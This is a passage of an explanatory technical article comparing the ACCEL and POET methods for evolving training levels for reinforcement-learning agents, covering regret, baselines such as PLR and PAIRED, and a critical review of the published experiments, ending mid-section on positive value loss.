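# ACCEL and POET, two ways of evolving hard levels for reinforcement-learning agents

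## Levels, regret and the two test environments

ACCEL and POET both train reinforcement-learning agents on levels generated during training. They start with very simple levels and produce new ones by making small random changes to levels that have already proved useful. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the older method, which evolves a population of obstacle courses for a simulated walker and trains a separate agent on each course. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, which trains a single agent and keeps the altered levels on which that agent seems to fall furthest short of what is possible.

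A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, which in all the work discussed here is a neural network. The return is the total reward over one attempt (an episode), usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

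An environment has free parameters, which in a maze are the positions of the walls, the agent's start and the goal. Fixing all of them gives a level. The sequence of levels an agent meets during training is its curriculum. The choice of curriculum matters because reinforcement-learning agents often fail in surroundings only slightly different from the ones they trained in, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues noted in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). One response is to let a teacher process choose or build levels based on how the agent is doing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named this family of methods unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020).

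### Why random levels stop teaching

The simplest curriculum draws every parameter at random. In a grid with 169 free cells there are about 7 × 10^50 ways to choose which cells hold walls, and hardly any of them look like a maze. Scattered blocks leave mostly open ground, which an agent can cross without learning to back out of a dead end. Dennis and colleagues trained agents on random layouts and tested them on two hand-built mazes, a spiral labyrinth and a branching maze. The agents solved neither in any trial.

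A larger design space makes instructive levels harder to find. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give the example of a maze with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door like any other wall and ignore the key. Occasionally the door blocks the only route to the goal, and the agent needs a new skill. Methods that depend on random generation coped in small grids of this kind but failed in larger ones.

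The agent's own progress causes a second problem. A beginner can learn something from almost any level it has a chance of solving. A competent agent finds most of those levels trivial and still learns nothing from unsolvable ones, so fewer levels are useful to it. Random sampling can't adjust as the useful levels change. Among the sample mazes in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), the random ones at the end of training still include both impossible and trivial layouts.

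But how quickly this happens depends a good deal on the random generator. Jiang and colleagues ran their maze experiments with up to 25 wall blocks per level and with up to 50. With 50, plain random sampling produced enough accidental structure that agents came close to solving most of the test mazes after 500 million training steps, and the cleverer methods improved little on it. They reported the 25-block setting as their main result because it showed clearer differences between the methods. When random levels do poorly, the generator's settings are therefore partly responsible, and they are worth checking before crediting the rival method.

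### Regret

If random choice is wasteful, the teacher needs a rule for telling good levels from bad. Regret is the rule behind ACCEL and several of its relatives. For a policy π on a level θ,

Regret(π, θ) = V(π\*, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected return and π\* is the best possible policy for that level. Take three levels:

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
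| A (unsolvable) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A teacher that selects the level with the lowest return picks A, where no amount of practice will raise the agent's score above 0, while one that selects the level with the highest regret picks B. If practice then raises the agent's return on B to 0.85, the regret there drops to 0.05, and C now has the highest regret, at 0.1. The teacher therefore switches to C without needing a hand-written schedule of difficulty.

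Researchers in robust control have used the lowest-return teacher, known as a minimax adversary, for years, so it is a serious baseline. Dennis and colleagues compared it with a regret-seeking adversary on a simulated one-legged hopper, where each adversary pushed on the hopper's joints. They capped the adversary's strength for the first 300 iterations. After they removed the cap, the lowest-return adversary held the hopper's reward at zero for the rest of training, while the regret-seeking one kept the task feasible.

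Regret also tends to favour the easiest level that the agent still fails, provided the reward includes some bonus for speed. Suppose the agent fails two mazes, and the reward for success is 1 minus the fraction of the time limit used. If the best route takes a tenth of the limit in one maze and half of it in the other, the regrets are 0.9 and 0.5, so the maze with the quicker route is favoured. This is useful for a curriculum, but only to a degree, because regret measures how much return the agent is missing, and training may not be able to close a large gap soon.

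There is also a theoretical argument for using regret. Training can be treated as a game in which the teacher tries to raise regret and the agent tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues proved that such a policy solves every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. Choosing levels by lowest return or at random gives no such guarantee. In one of their counterexamples, a policy scores 100 on one level and −1 on another, but maximising the worst-case score selects a policy that scores 0 on both. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

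A more practical difficulty is that the best policy, π\*, is unknown. Finding it for each candidate level would mean solving the problem that the curriculum is supposed to help with, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats exact regret as intractable in any complex environment. Every working method uses a stand-in. ACCEL uses positive value loss, roughly how far outcomes exceeded the agent's predictions. POET doesn't use regret and admits a new level if the agents' scores on it fall inside a fixed band, its minimal criterion.

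### The methods that serve as yardsticks

Domain randomisation trains on randomly sampled levels without selecting among them. It can be described as a teacher that gets the same payoff whatever level it proposes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites its successes in robotics and in the magnetic control of fusion plasmas, but the method looks weaker against current alternatives. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. For each of 20 combinations of robot and test set, it listed the best method and any that were not significantly worse. Domain randomisation over the full range of terrain was on none of the 20 lists.

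PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) learns to build levels. One network, the generator, lays out a level piece by piece. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, then attempt it several times, and the generator's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. An impossible level earns the generator nothing, since both agents score zero. With PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues got success rates of 40% on the labyrinth and 18% on the branching maze, both of which had defeated the randomly trained agents. PAIRED did worse in later tests. When Jiang and colleagues moved it to a car-racing game, the generator exploited incidental differences between the two agents, and the tracks became simpler over time. The protagonist averaged 19 points on replicas of Formula One circuits, against 341 for domain randomisation. One reason is that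 the generator takes many building steps before it gets any reward. On the five four-legged robots, Gilewicz and colleagues found plain PAIRED among the leaders on only one, and on that robot all fourteen methods scored nearly alike on the easier random terrain.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) filters random levels instead of building them. It keeps a level buffer, a store of the highest-scoring levels so far. Before each episode, it either replays a level from the buffer, with a set probability, or draws a new random one. Replay favors levels with high scores and levels it has not used recently. The original version, in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), scored a level by the size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return, counting both overestimates and underestimates, on the reasoning that large errors mean the agent has more to learn.

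In the robust version of PLR, the agent still plays new random levels, but only so that the method can score them, and the policy is updated only on replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues based this change on the equilibrium argument, because training on unfiltered levels pulls the policy towards doing well on unstructured levels at the expense of its worst-case performance. They also replaced the old score with estimates of regret. On the Formula One circuits, the robust version averaged 534 points against 408 for the original, with half as many policy updates. In the 25-block mazes, its average test return after 250 million steps was 0.6 against the original's 0.5, but the advantage became statistically clear only when the robust version had run long enough to match the original's number of updates. ACCEL adds editing to this robust version, which Parker-Holder and colleagues call "PLR"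 and use as their main point of comparison.

### The maze

The first test environment is a grid of 15 × 15 cells. A wall runs round the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 cells where a level may have a block, the goal or the agent's starting point. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 patch in front of it and knows which way it is facing. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. The software offers four more actions, which do nothing useful here. Because the agent sees so little of the grid at once, its policy network needs a memory.

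An agent that reaches the goal after T steps receives a reward of 1 − T/250, and one that runs out of its 250 steps receives 0. A very slow success therefore earns almost the same reward as a failure. The theoretical guarantee above about solving every solvable level assumes a clear gap between the two rewards, so it does not apply to the maze, and good results there are only experimental findings.

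Agents are tested on held-out levels without further training. Some are fixed mazes designed by people, including a set of sixteen connected rooms, a spiral labyrinth and a branching maze. Others come from separate generators, such as one that places the goal at the end of a random corridor, so the agent must back out of any wrong corridor it enters.

### BipedalWalker

In the second environment, a two-legged robot walks from left to right over a two-dimensional landscape. The environment is a modified version of BipedalWalkerHardcore from OpenAI Gym. The policy receives 24 numbers. Ten are distance readings from a simulated laser rangefinder, and the other 14 give the angle and speed of the hull, the positions and speeds of the joints, and whether each foot touches the ground. The policy outputs four torques, one for each hip and knee.

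Unlike the maze, the walker environment gives a reward at every step. Moving forward increases the score, while tilting the hull and using torque reduce it slightly. A fall subtracts 100 and ends the episode, which otherwise runs until the robot finishes the course or reaches 2,000 time steps. Because the penalty for falling is so large, a robot on terrain that is too hard can score higher by standing still in front of an obstacle than by trying to cross it, and training may settle on that behavior. Wang and colleagues count a level as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230, a threshold that also rules out very inefficient gaits.

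Eight parameters describe the terrain. Stump height, gap width and stair height have two each, the minimum and maximum of a range from which the environment samples the size of each obstacle. The number of steps in a staircase and the roughness of the ground have one each. A random seed determines the remaining details, so the same eight values with a different seed give a different level.

To grade the levels that POET had produced, Wang and colleagues set three thresholds, all well above the values in the original Hardcore course:

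| | Top of stump-height range | Top of gap-width range | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET's threshold | 2.4 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Original Hardcore course | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A level is challenging if it reaches one threshold, very challenging if it reaches two, and extremely challenging if it reaches all three. For example, a level with stumps up to 2.6, gaps up to 6.4 and a roughness of 3.0 would be very challenging. Parker-Holder and colleagues used the same scale for ACCEL and called a level easy if it reached none of the thresholds.

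The scale is a coarse measure of terrain difficulty. It leaves out stairs, because the POET runs it is based on had stairs switched off. It also leaves out the bottom of each range, so a course with mostly low stumps and an occasional tall one gets the same mark as a course where every stump is tall. Random terrain can easily score highly. Roughness can go up to 10, for example, so a uniform random draw passes the roughness threshold 55% of the time. Unlike random mazes, which tend to be too easy, much of the walker's random terrain is therefore too hard for a beginner, and Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that this is why the methods that rely on random sampling did so poorly there.

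## The case for co-evolving levels with paired agents

Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley built POET because they believed that training an agent on gradually harder versions of a course often fails to prepare it for a hard one. They argue that nobody can know beforehand which easier problems lead to the solution of a hard problem, and that the useful ones may look nothing like it. They therefore prefer to pursue many lines of problems at once and keep checking whether an agent trained on one line can help on another.

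### Stepping stones

The view grew out of earlier work on evolutionary search. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that an objective function, which scores each candidate by its progress towards a goal, can lead a search into a dead end. For example, a program looking for a way through a maze might keep the candidates that finish closest to the exit in a straight line. If a blind alley runs up to the wall beside the exit, the program can get stuck there. If the correct route first leads away from the exit, its early stages score badly. Their alternative, novelty search, drops the goal and keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to how societies fund science and educate children.

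In this literature, a stepping stone is an intermediate result that makes a later one possible. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the original POET paper, gives the example of vacuum tubes, which the computer depended on. Someone trying to build a computer by improving the abacus would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes. Anecdotes like this show that unplanned routes exist, but they are chosen from successes, so they can't show how often a planned route would have worked too.

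Somewhat better evidence comes from the Innovation Engine, a program that evolved pictures that an image classifier would recognise. It kept the best picture for each of many categories and tried every new picture in all of them. As Wang and colleagues recount, the pictures that did well in one category often had ancestors in seemingly unrelated ones. POET applies the same idea to obstacle courses, but it also has to create the courses.

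Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) made the strongest claim for co-evolution in *POET*, the blog post that announced the method. They called generating problems and solutions together "the only realistic approach" for a range of very hard challenges. They also said that the best curriculum is often backwards, with practice on a harder task improving the solution to a simpler one. If they are right, training directly on a hard course should fail, and so should a sensible hand-made curriculum, while agents that move between lines of levels should succeed. POET's experiments tested each of these predictions in some way.

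### From minimal criterion coevolution to POET

POET's closest predecessor is an algorithm that Brant and Stanley (2017) tested on mazes in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe a minimal criterion as the least an organism must do before it may produce offspring. In nature, this means surviving long enough to reproduce. An organism that meets the criterion doesn't have to be better than its rivals.

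Brant and Stanley evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that tried to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. Although the algorithm did not measure progress or explicitly reward novelty, a single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that solved them.

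Wang and colleagues saw two limitations in this scheme. Once a network solves a maze, nothing pushes it to solve the maze well. And a new maze survives only if some existing network can already solve it, so difficulty can rise only by drift. Minimal criterion coevolution discards a slightly harder maze that no network can solve yet, even if one could learn to solve it with a moderate amount of training.

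POET would probably keep the level, because its criterion is only that an existing agent can make some progress on a new level without finding it trivial. POET then trains an agent on that level. It also favours levels unlike those it has already made, and regularly tries each agent on the other levels.

### How POET makes new levels

POET's list of levels and their agents starts with one entry, a flat course whose agent is a neural network with random weights. On every iteration, POET trains each agent for one step. Less often, it makes new levels (every 150 iterations in the 2020 experiments) and attempts transfers (every 25).

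Wang and colleagues gave a detailed history of one flat level from the original runs. By iteration 400 its agent scored 298, so the level qualified as a parent. A level may have offspring once its agent scores at least 200, which usually means that the agent can reach the end of the course, although solving it requires a score of 230.

To make children, POET picks a qualifying parent at random, copies its encoding, changes some or all of the parameters and draws a new random seed. It repeats this until it has up to 512 children. The size of the changes is fixed:

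| Parameter | First mutation | Later mutations, up or down | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (range) | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width (range) | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Stair height (range) | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps in a staircase | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, 0 to 0.6 | random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

Mutating the flat level's stump parameter once produces a course with stumps between 0 and 0.4 high. A later mutation can raise the maximum height to 0.6.

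Because these steps are small, hard levels take many generations to evolve. An extremely challenging level needs gaps up to 6.0 wide. The first gap mutation gives 0.8, and reaching 6.0 takes 13 more increases of 0.4. Such a level is therefore at least 14 generations away from flat ground, and on each level in between, an agent had to score 200 before that level could be mutated.

Each child level starts with a copy of its parent's agent, and POET keeps the child only if this copy scores between 50 and 300 on it, a rule called the minimal criterion. On the stump-covered child of the flat level, the agent scored 207 at iteration 400. It often stumbled but made good progress. POET would have discarded the child if the stumps had stopped the agent at once, or if the level had been so easy that the agent scored more than 300.

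POET then ranks the remaining children by novelty, which is the average distance from a child's encoding to the five nearest encodings it has on record:

N(E, L) = (1/5) · Σⱼ ‖e(E) − e(Eⱼ)‖, for j = 1 to 5

Here e(E) is the new level E encoded as a list of numbers. L contains the encodings of all active and retired levels, and E₁ to E₅ are the five levels in it nearest to E. Suppose five earlier levels differ only in the top of their stump range, with values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. A child at 1.0 then has a novelty of 0.28, and a child at 1.6 ranks higher with a novelty of 0.64. Counting retired levels keeps POET from returning to courses it has already used.

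The formula compares the courses' parameters, not the agents' behavior, so two courses can be far apart by this measure even if they require the same gait. *Enhanced POET* replaced it with a measure based on how the agents rank on each level.

Working down the ranking, POET tries the other active agents on each child and pairs the child with whichever performs best. It then applies the 50-to-300 test again, because a level that was suitably hard for the parent's agent may be trivial for another one. It stops after admitting a fixed number of children, a number that Wang and colleagues don't report. If the list now holds more than 20 levels, POET removes the oldest ones and their agents.

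The original paper is inconsistent about which children have priority when too many pass the test. According to its main text, POET admits those with the lowest scores first, but its pseudocode ranks them by novelty, and the blog post and the 2020 paper also describe a novelty ranking. Anyone rebuilding POET has to choose between preferring low scores, which would push directly towards harder levels, and preferring novelty, which pushes towards variety. The two rankings may often pick similar children early in a run, when most recorded levels are close to flat ground and the most unusual encodings tend to be harder.

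*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) offers a little evidence on whether the minimal criterion is needed. It describes PINSKY, a system that applies POET's loop to a simple dungeon game in which the agent has to fetch a key and carry it to a door while monsters chase it. PINSKY's minimal criterion rejects a level as too easy if an agent acting at random can win, and as too hard if a planning program can't. When Dharna and colleagues switched this filter off, the levels became much more alike. Agents solved 61% of levels in the one-door version of the game, compared with 90% and 83% in two comparable runs with the filter. In the version with several doors, they solved 10% without the filter and 29% with it. However, some of the unfiltered levels may have been impossible, which would lower the percentage solved however good the agents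 were, and there was only one unfiltered run of each version.

### How POET trains the agents

POET improves each agent with evolution strategies, a method that needs to know only how well an agent scored over a whole episode. The walker's network has two hidden layers of 40 units each, and its roughly 2,800 weights form one long list of numbers, θ. The method makes n slightly altered copies of θ, runs each copy on the level and moves θ towards the copies that scored well. The i-th copy is θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the alterations. The update is

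θ_new = θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ E(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

where E(·) is the score on the level and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

An example with a single weight shows why this works. Suppose the weight θ is 1 and σ is 0.1, and take two copies with ε = +1 and ε = −1, so their weights are 1.1 and 0.9. If they score 10.2 and 9.8, multiplying each score by its ε and adding the results gives 10.2 − 9.8 = 0.4. Dividing by nσ, which is 0.2, gives 2, the slope of the score between the two copies. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises to 1.02. With thousands of weights, the same calculation over enough random copies estimates the direction to move all the weights to raise the score.

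POET uses 512 copies per step. It replaces their raw scores with ranks, which prevents a few extreme episodes from dominating the sum, and passes the result to Adam, a standard routine that adjusts step sizes. Over time, both σ and the learning rate shrink to a tenth of their initial values, which makes the search finer. Both return to their initial values whenever a level receives a new agent by transfer or POET creates a new level.

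Evolution strategies, like other methods that follow a slope, can get stuck. If all the slightly altered copies do worse than the current agent, the search stays where it is, even when a very different gait would score far higher. A walker that stands still in front of an obstacle is stuck in this way. An agent from another level may already have a better gait, and POET can transfer that agent to the level where the walker is stuck.

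### Transfer

In a transfer attempt, POET tests all the other active agents on a level. It tests each one once unchanged (a direct transfer) and once after a single training step on the new level (a proposal transfer). If the best candidate outscores the level's current agent, it replaces that agent. The level the candidate came from keeps its own agent.

Agents can also transfer from a harder level back to an easier one, as happened on the flat level. Its agent had learned to move in a crouch, which is good enough on flat ground. The copy on the stump level had to stand up to get over the stumps, and at iteration 1,175 that upright agent went back to the flat parent level. The scores at that point were 311 on the flat level and 304 on the stumps. With more training, the flat level's agent reached 349. Wang and colleagues also kept training the crouching agent with transfers turned off, and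 it reached only 309. A curriculum that only moves on to harder levels would have missed this improvement, although this is one example and the agent could already finish the flat course.

Transfers were very common. In each of the three main runs, POET made between 18,798 and 19,014 replacement attempts, each of which compared all the candidates with the current agent on one level. A candidate replaced that agent in 53.6%, 49.3% and 48.9% of attempts in the three runs.

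Success rates this high are suspicious because the test favours the candidates over the resident agent. With 20 active levels, the resident competes against 38 candidates, the other 19 agents in two forms each. If all 39 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the resident would have a 1 in 39 chance of scoring highest.

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang and colleagues themselves took the replacement rate of about 50% as a sign of many false positives. Their stricter rule requires a candidate to beat the best of the resident's last five scores both before and after the extra training step. The rate fell to 22%, and POET made and solved equally hard levels with about 80% of the computation, so many of the original replacements were probably unnecessary. The extra training step does seem to matter, since a version without it performed poorly.

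### Training from scratch

Wang and colleagues first tested whether POET's levels need a curriculum by training new agents directly on five courses that POET had made and solved. The courses had wide gaps, rough hills, high stumps, oversized downward steps, and a mixture of gaps and stumps on rough ground. On each course they ran evolution strategies five times from random starting weights, for up to 16,000 steps, twice the limit in earlier work with the same method and walker.

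The best scores were 17.9 on the gaps, 39.6 on the hills, 13.6 on the stumps, 24.0 on the steps and 19.2 on the mixture. POET's agents had scored at least 230 on each. Evolution strategies had earlier done well on the original Hardcore course, so the method can work on some obstacle courses.

The comparison uses only one POET score per course, which makes the statistical test awkward, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Training directly on these courses with this method for this long plainly could not solve them. Anyone who believes in curricula of any kind would have expected that, however, and the result does not show that POET is better than a simpler curriculum.

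### A curriculum that heads straight for the target

The next control is more demanding because it gives the agent a curriculum aimed at the level it has to solve. Wang and colleagues ran POET three times, for up to 25,200 iterations each, with gaps, stumps and roughness switched on. From each run they drew six solved levels at random, two from each of the three grades of difficulty. They then tried five times to reach each of these 18 levels by a direct path.

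The direct path starts on flat ground. Each time the agent scores 200, it moves to a new level, where each obstacle parameter has an equal chance of staying the same or rising by one mutation step. A parameter stops rising once it matches the target's value. The attempt ends when the agent solves the target or has used as many training steps as POET used along the target's line of ancestors.

The direct-path control often solved the targets rated challenging, but failed on the very challenging and extremely challenging ones. Wang and colleagues measured how far it fell short by computing the distance from each target to the closest level the control had solved, scaled so that flat ground and a course with every parameter at its maximum are 1 apart. The distances grew with each grade of difficulty. This trend is weaker evidence than the failures themselves, because a curriculum that always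 stalled at the same point would also end up farther from the harder targets.

The control differs from POET in more than following a single line of levels, which limits what this result shows about the value of pursuing many lines at once. The control can only raise the difficulty, so an agent that gets stuck cannot go back and practise something easier, whereas POET's mutations can make levels easier or harder. The control also commits to one randomly drawn next level, while POET draws up to 512 and discards those on which the agent scores below 50. A single line of levels with both of these features would have been a fairer comparison, and these results don't show how far it would have got.

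The budget raises a similar problem. It covers only the target's ancestors, but POET was training up to 19 other agents at the same time, any of which might supply a transfer. Someone who wants to solve one particular course has to run all that training. But a POET run solves many courses, so counting the whole run against a single target would be unfair to POET.

The choice of targets is a bigger weakness, and it also affects the from-scratch experiment. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from levels that POET had already solved, so POET's success rate was bound to be 100%. If two methods each solved a tenth of all hard levels, independently of each other, and the targets came from the first method's successes, the first would score 100% and the second about 10%. Taking the targets from the second method's successes would reverse the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended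 method calls for some analysis after the fact, and that POET can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. Someone with a specific course to solve would need that guarantee, or at least a success rate.

*Enhanced POET*, which changed the way POET encodes levels, repeated both experiments on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues took 15 targets from five new runs, picking the level with the lowest initial score from the early, middle and late part of each run. They trained agents with evolution strategies and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm whose settings they tuned on three of the targets. The new direct path began with flat ground and raised the target's whole landscape to its full height in steps of 2%. They made five attempts at every combination, for a total of 300 training runs.

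Both kinds of control solved early targets but did far worse than POET on later ones. Neither algorithm solved any late target when trained on it directly. The original failures were therefore not specific to evolution strategies or one type of terrain, nor the result of luck in three runs. But the targets were again levels that POET had solved, and the curriculum again followed a single path that only got harder.

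### Turning transfer off

The main evidence for many connected lines is the third control. Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfers disabled, so agents could not move between existing levels. These runs kept the many lines of levels, the 50-to-300 test, the novelty ranking and the training method. This comparison avoids the problem with the targets because each version makes its own levels and is credited with those it solves.

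The runs without transfer solved no extremely challenging levels, while all three full runs solved some. Wang and colleagues also measured how well each version covered the range of possible levels. They drew 1,000 random levels from each grade of difficulty and found the distance from each to the nearest level that a version had made and solved. Full POET's levels were closer (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶).

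That p-value overstates the certainty because it treats 3,000 sampled points as independent evidence, when the experiment consisted of only six runs. If transfer made no difference and three of the six runs solved extremely challenging levels, the chance that these would be exactly the three with transfer is 1 in 20. The result is striking but worth repeating with more runs. *Enhanced POET* cites the result but does not repeat the experiment.

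Disabling transfer also reduces the amount of training. Each one-step transfer candidate requires a full training step, and 20 active levels produce 380 candidates per round. If the rounds came every 25 iterations, as they did in 2020 and as the number of attempts in the original runs suggests, ordinary training took 500 steps between rounds. Full POET would then have used about three-quarters more training steps than a run of equal length without transfer. Wang and colleagues don't say that they compensated for this.

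A successful transfer also resets the learning rate and the size of the random alterations to their initial values. About half of all transfer attempts succeeded in the full runs, so these settings were reset about every 50 iterations on a typical level, and its agent kept making large exploratory changes. Without transfers, the settings are at their initial values only when POET creates the level, and the search then gets steadily finer. The resets could therefore account for some of the benefit that Wang and colleagues credit to borrowed skills. The published controls don't include runs with regular resets but no transfers, which would separate the two explanations.

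Even if borrowed agents account for the gain, their source still matters. According to the stepping-stone argument, unlikely sources will sometimes be important. If nearly all the useful agents came from levels almost identical to the ones they were moved to, a much narrower search might do as well.

Dharna and colleagues looked into this by sorting PINSKY's levels into clusters after the runs had ended, based on six features such as the number of monsters and the length of the route from the key to the door. Most transfers took place within a cluster, including 66% in one of the runs with several doors. But in the six runs that used the minimal criterion, they report that 39% to 75% of the solved levels had involved a transfer from a different cluster. They conclude that these rarer transfers were crucial to the system's success.

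The figures don't establish that. A level can receive many transfers while it is on the list, so even if only a third of transfers cross between clusters, a large share of levels will receive at least one by chance. The useful comparison would be with unsolved levels, or with a run that blocked only the transfers between clusters. Dharna and colleagues never switched transfer off. Their table's caption also describes the same percentages differently, as the chance that a level was solved given a transfer from another cluster.

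PINSKY did produce a clear case of the backward help that Wang and colleagues had described. One level differed from its parent only in the position of a monster, which now stood on the shortest path to the key. The agent on this harder level never solved it, but when a copy of that agent moved to the parent level, it solved that one, which had also been unsolved. A planner would have had little reason to expect help from a harder level that no agent had solved. However, the two levels were nearly identical, so a search limited to close relatives would have found the same solution.

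## The case for editing levels that show high regret

POET's 50-to-300 test for new levels makes sense only for the walker, where a good run earns a little over 300. In a maze, where returns run from 0 to 1, the same test would reject every level, and someone would have to find a new range by trial and error. POET also trains up to 20 agents at once. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues argue that using regret makes it possible to keep POET's way of making levels by mutation without having to find such a range or train so many agents.

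### Regret as a measure of fitness

In evolutionary search, a candidate's fitness score determines whether it survives. ACCEL uses a level's estimated regret as its fitness. Regret is defined for any environment with a reward, so nobody has to know in advance what a good score looks like. Because regret is low on levels that are too easy and zero on impossible ones, it also replaces the two limits set by hand in POET. The units of the reward matter little, because ACCEL ranks levels against each other rather than comparing them with a fixed number.

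Using regret also removes one reason for keeping many agents. Each POET agent adapts to its own course, so someone has to choose which of the 20 agents to use on a new course. Parker-Holder and colleagues call this the agent selection problem. ACCEL measures regret for a single agent, fits the curriculum to that agent, and produces one policy to use on every course. It runs on a single graphics card, whereas evolutionary methods like POET typically need a cluster of processors.

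The other half of the argument is that PLR can identify a high-regret level but doesn't use it to create new ones. Suppose 30 blocks happen to form a maze with a long dead end. PLR can replay that maze, but a second maze with a similar dead end and a different exit will appear only if the random generator happens to produce one. PAIRED builds levels deliberately, but its generator is hard to train. In their conference talk, Parker-Holder and colleagues summarised their alternative as a single step, editing the levels already in PLR's buffer.

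The ACCEL paper's claim that the method needs no domain-specific knowledge goes a little too far. Someone still has to decide what counts as an edit, how large it should be and which levels to start from. For the walker, ACCEL's edit sizes are the same as POET's mutation sizes. Regret replaces only the hand-made test for admitting a level.

"Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design", the ACCEL paper, also describes POET as looking for the levels with the lowest return. It presents the lowest-return adversary in its experiments as POET's objective without the hand-coded limits. That adversary did very badly, but its results are not evidence about POET, because POET depends heavily on those limits and on transferring agents between levels.

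### The loop

ACCEL starts by putting some levels from a generator into the buffer. In the main version, the generator makes only very simple levels, such as empty rooms. Each later round either takes a new level from the generator or replays a stored one, as in PLR.

ACCEL handles a new level as robust PLR does: the agent plays it with learning switched off, and the level enters the buffer if its score is high enough. A replay involves more steps:

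1. ACCEL draws a level from the buffer.
2. The agent plays it and updates its policy.
3. ACCEL copies the level and makes a few edits to the copy.
4. The agent plays the edited copy with learning switched off.
5. ACCEL scores both levels, updates the original's place in the buffer and stores the copy if its score is high enough.

A new level enters a full buffer only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring level there. ACCEL also rescores the original level, so its score falls as the agent masters it, and eventually a harder level replaces it.

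An edited level that gets into the buffer can itself be edited later, so the changes accumulate. Parker-Holder and colleagues traced one maze back 63 generations to its starting level. At five edits per generation, that makes 315 edits, though some will have undone others.

The draw in the first step strongly favours the highest-scoring levels. ACCEL inherits PLR's scheme, which gives each level a weight of 1/rank^(1/β), where the highest-scoring level has rank 1. With β at 0.3, as in the maze experiments, the second level has only a tenth of the first level's weight. Errors in the scores therefore have a large effect on what the agent practises, although a separate term, with 30% of the total probability, favours levels that ACCEL has not replayed recently.

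### Edits and settings

In the maze, an edit adds a block, removes a block or moves the goal. If a new block lands on the goal or the agent's starting point, ACCEL keeps the block and moves the goal or starting point to a random position after the remaining edits. For the walker, ACCEL picks one of the eight terrain parameters at random and raises or lowers it by one of POET's mutation steps.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also used a small grid with lava, where an edit adds or removes a lava tile. The settings for the three environments were:

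| | Lava grid | Maze | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits per new level | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Levels in the buffer | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| ACCEL's replay rate | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| PLR's replay rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choice of edits | Learned | Random | Random |

The learned editor in the lava grid is a network trained with reinforcement learning to make edits that raise the level's score. Parker-Holder and colleagues tried both kinds of editor in the two grid environments and kept the one that did better in each.

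ACCEL and PLR have very different replay rates but use similar amounts of experience. For every 100 replays in the maze, ACCEL also plays about 25 new levels and 100 edited ones, or 225 levels in all, while PLR plays 100 new levels, or 200 in all. That ratio agrees with the reported totals of 369 million steps for ACCEL and 327 million for PLR after 20,000 policy updates. In the walker experiments, ACCEL used about 6% more steps than PLR. Parker-Holder and colleagues compare the methods after equal numbers of updates, which gives ACCEL a slight advantage in total experience but the same amount of training.

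ACCEL could stop drawing new levels once its buffer holds enough of them, but a comparison on lava grids suggests that the buffer would then become too uniform. One version had a buffer of 4,000 levels and drew no new ones, while the other had a buffer of 10,000 and drew a new level 10% of the time. In the smaller buffer, descendants of ten starting levels made up a much larger share of the highest-scoring levels, and the agent did worse on test grids with ten lava tiles. Because the versions differed in both buffer size and the use of new levels, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

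### Positive value loss

ACCEL's stand-in for regret uses value estimates the learning algorithm already produces. ACCEL trains the agent with PPO, which fits a value function V alongside the policy. At each step, V predicts the return the agent will get from that point on.

The temporal-difference error at step t measures how much the prediction improves or worsens over one step:

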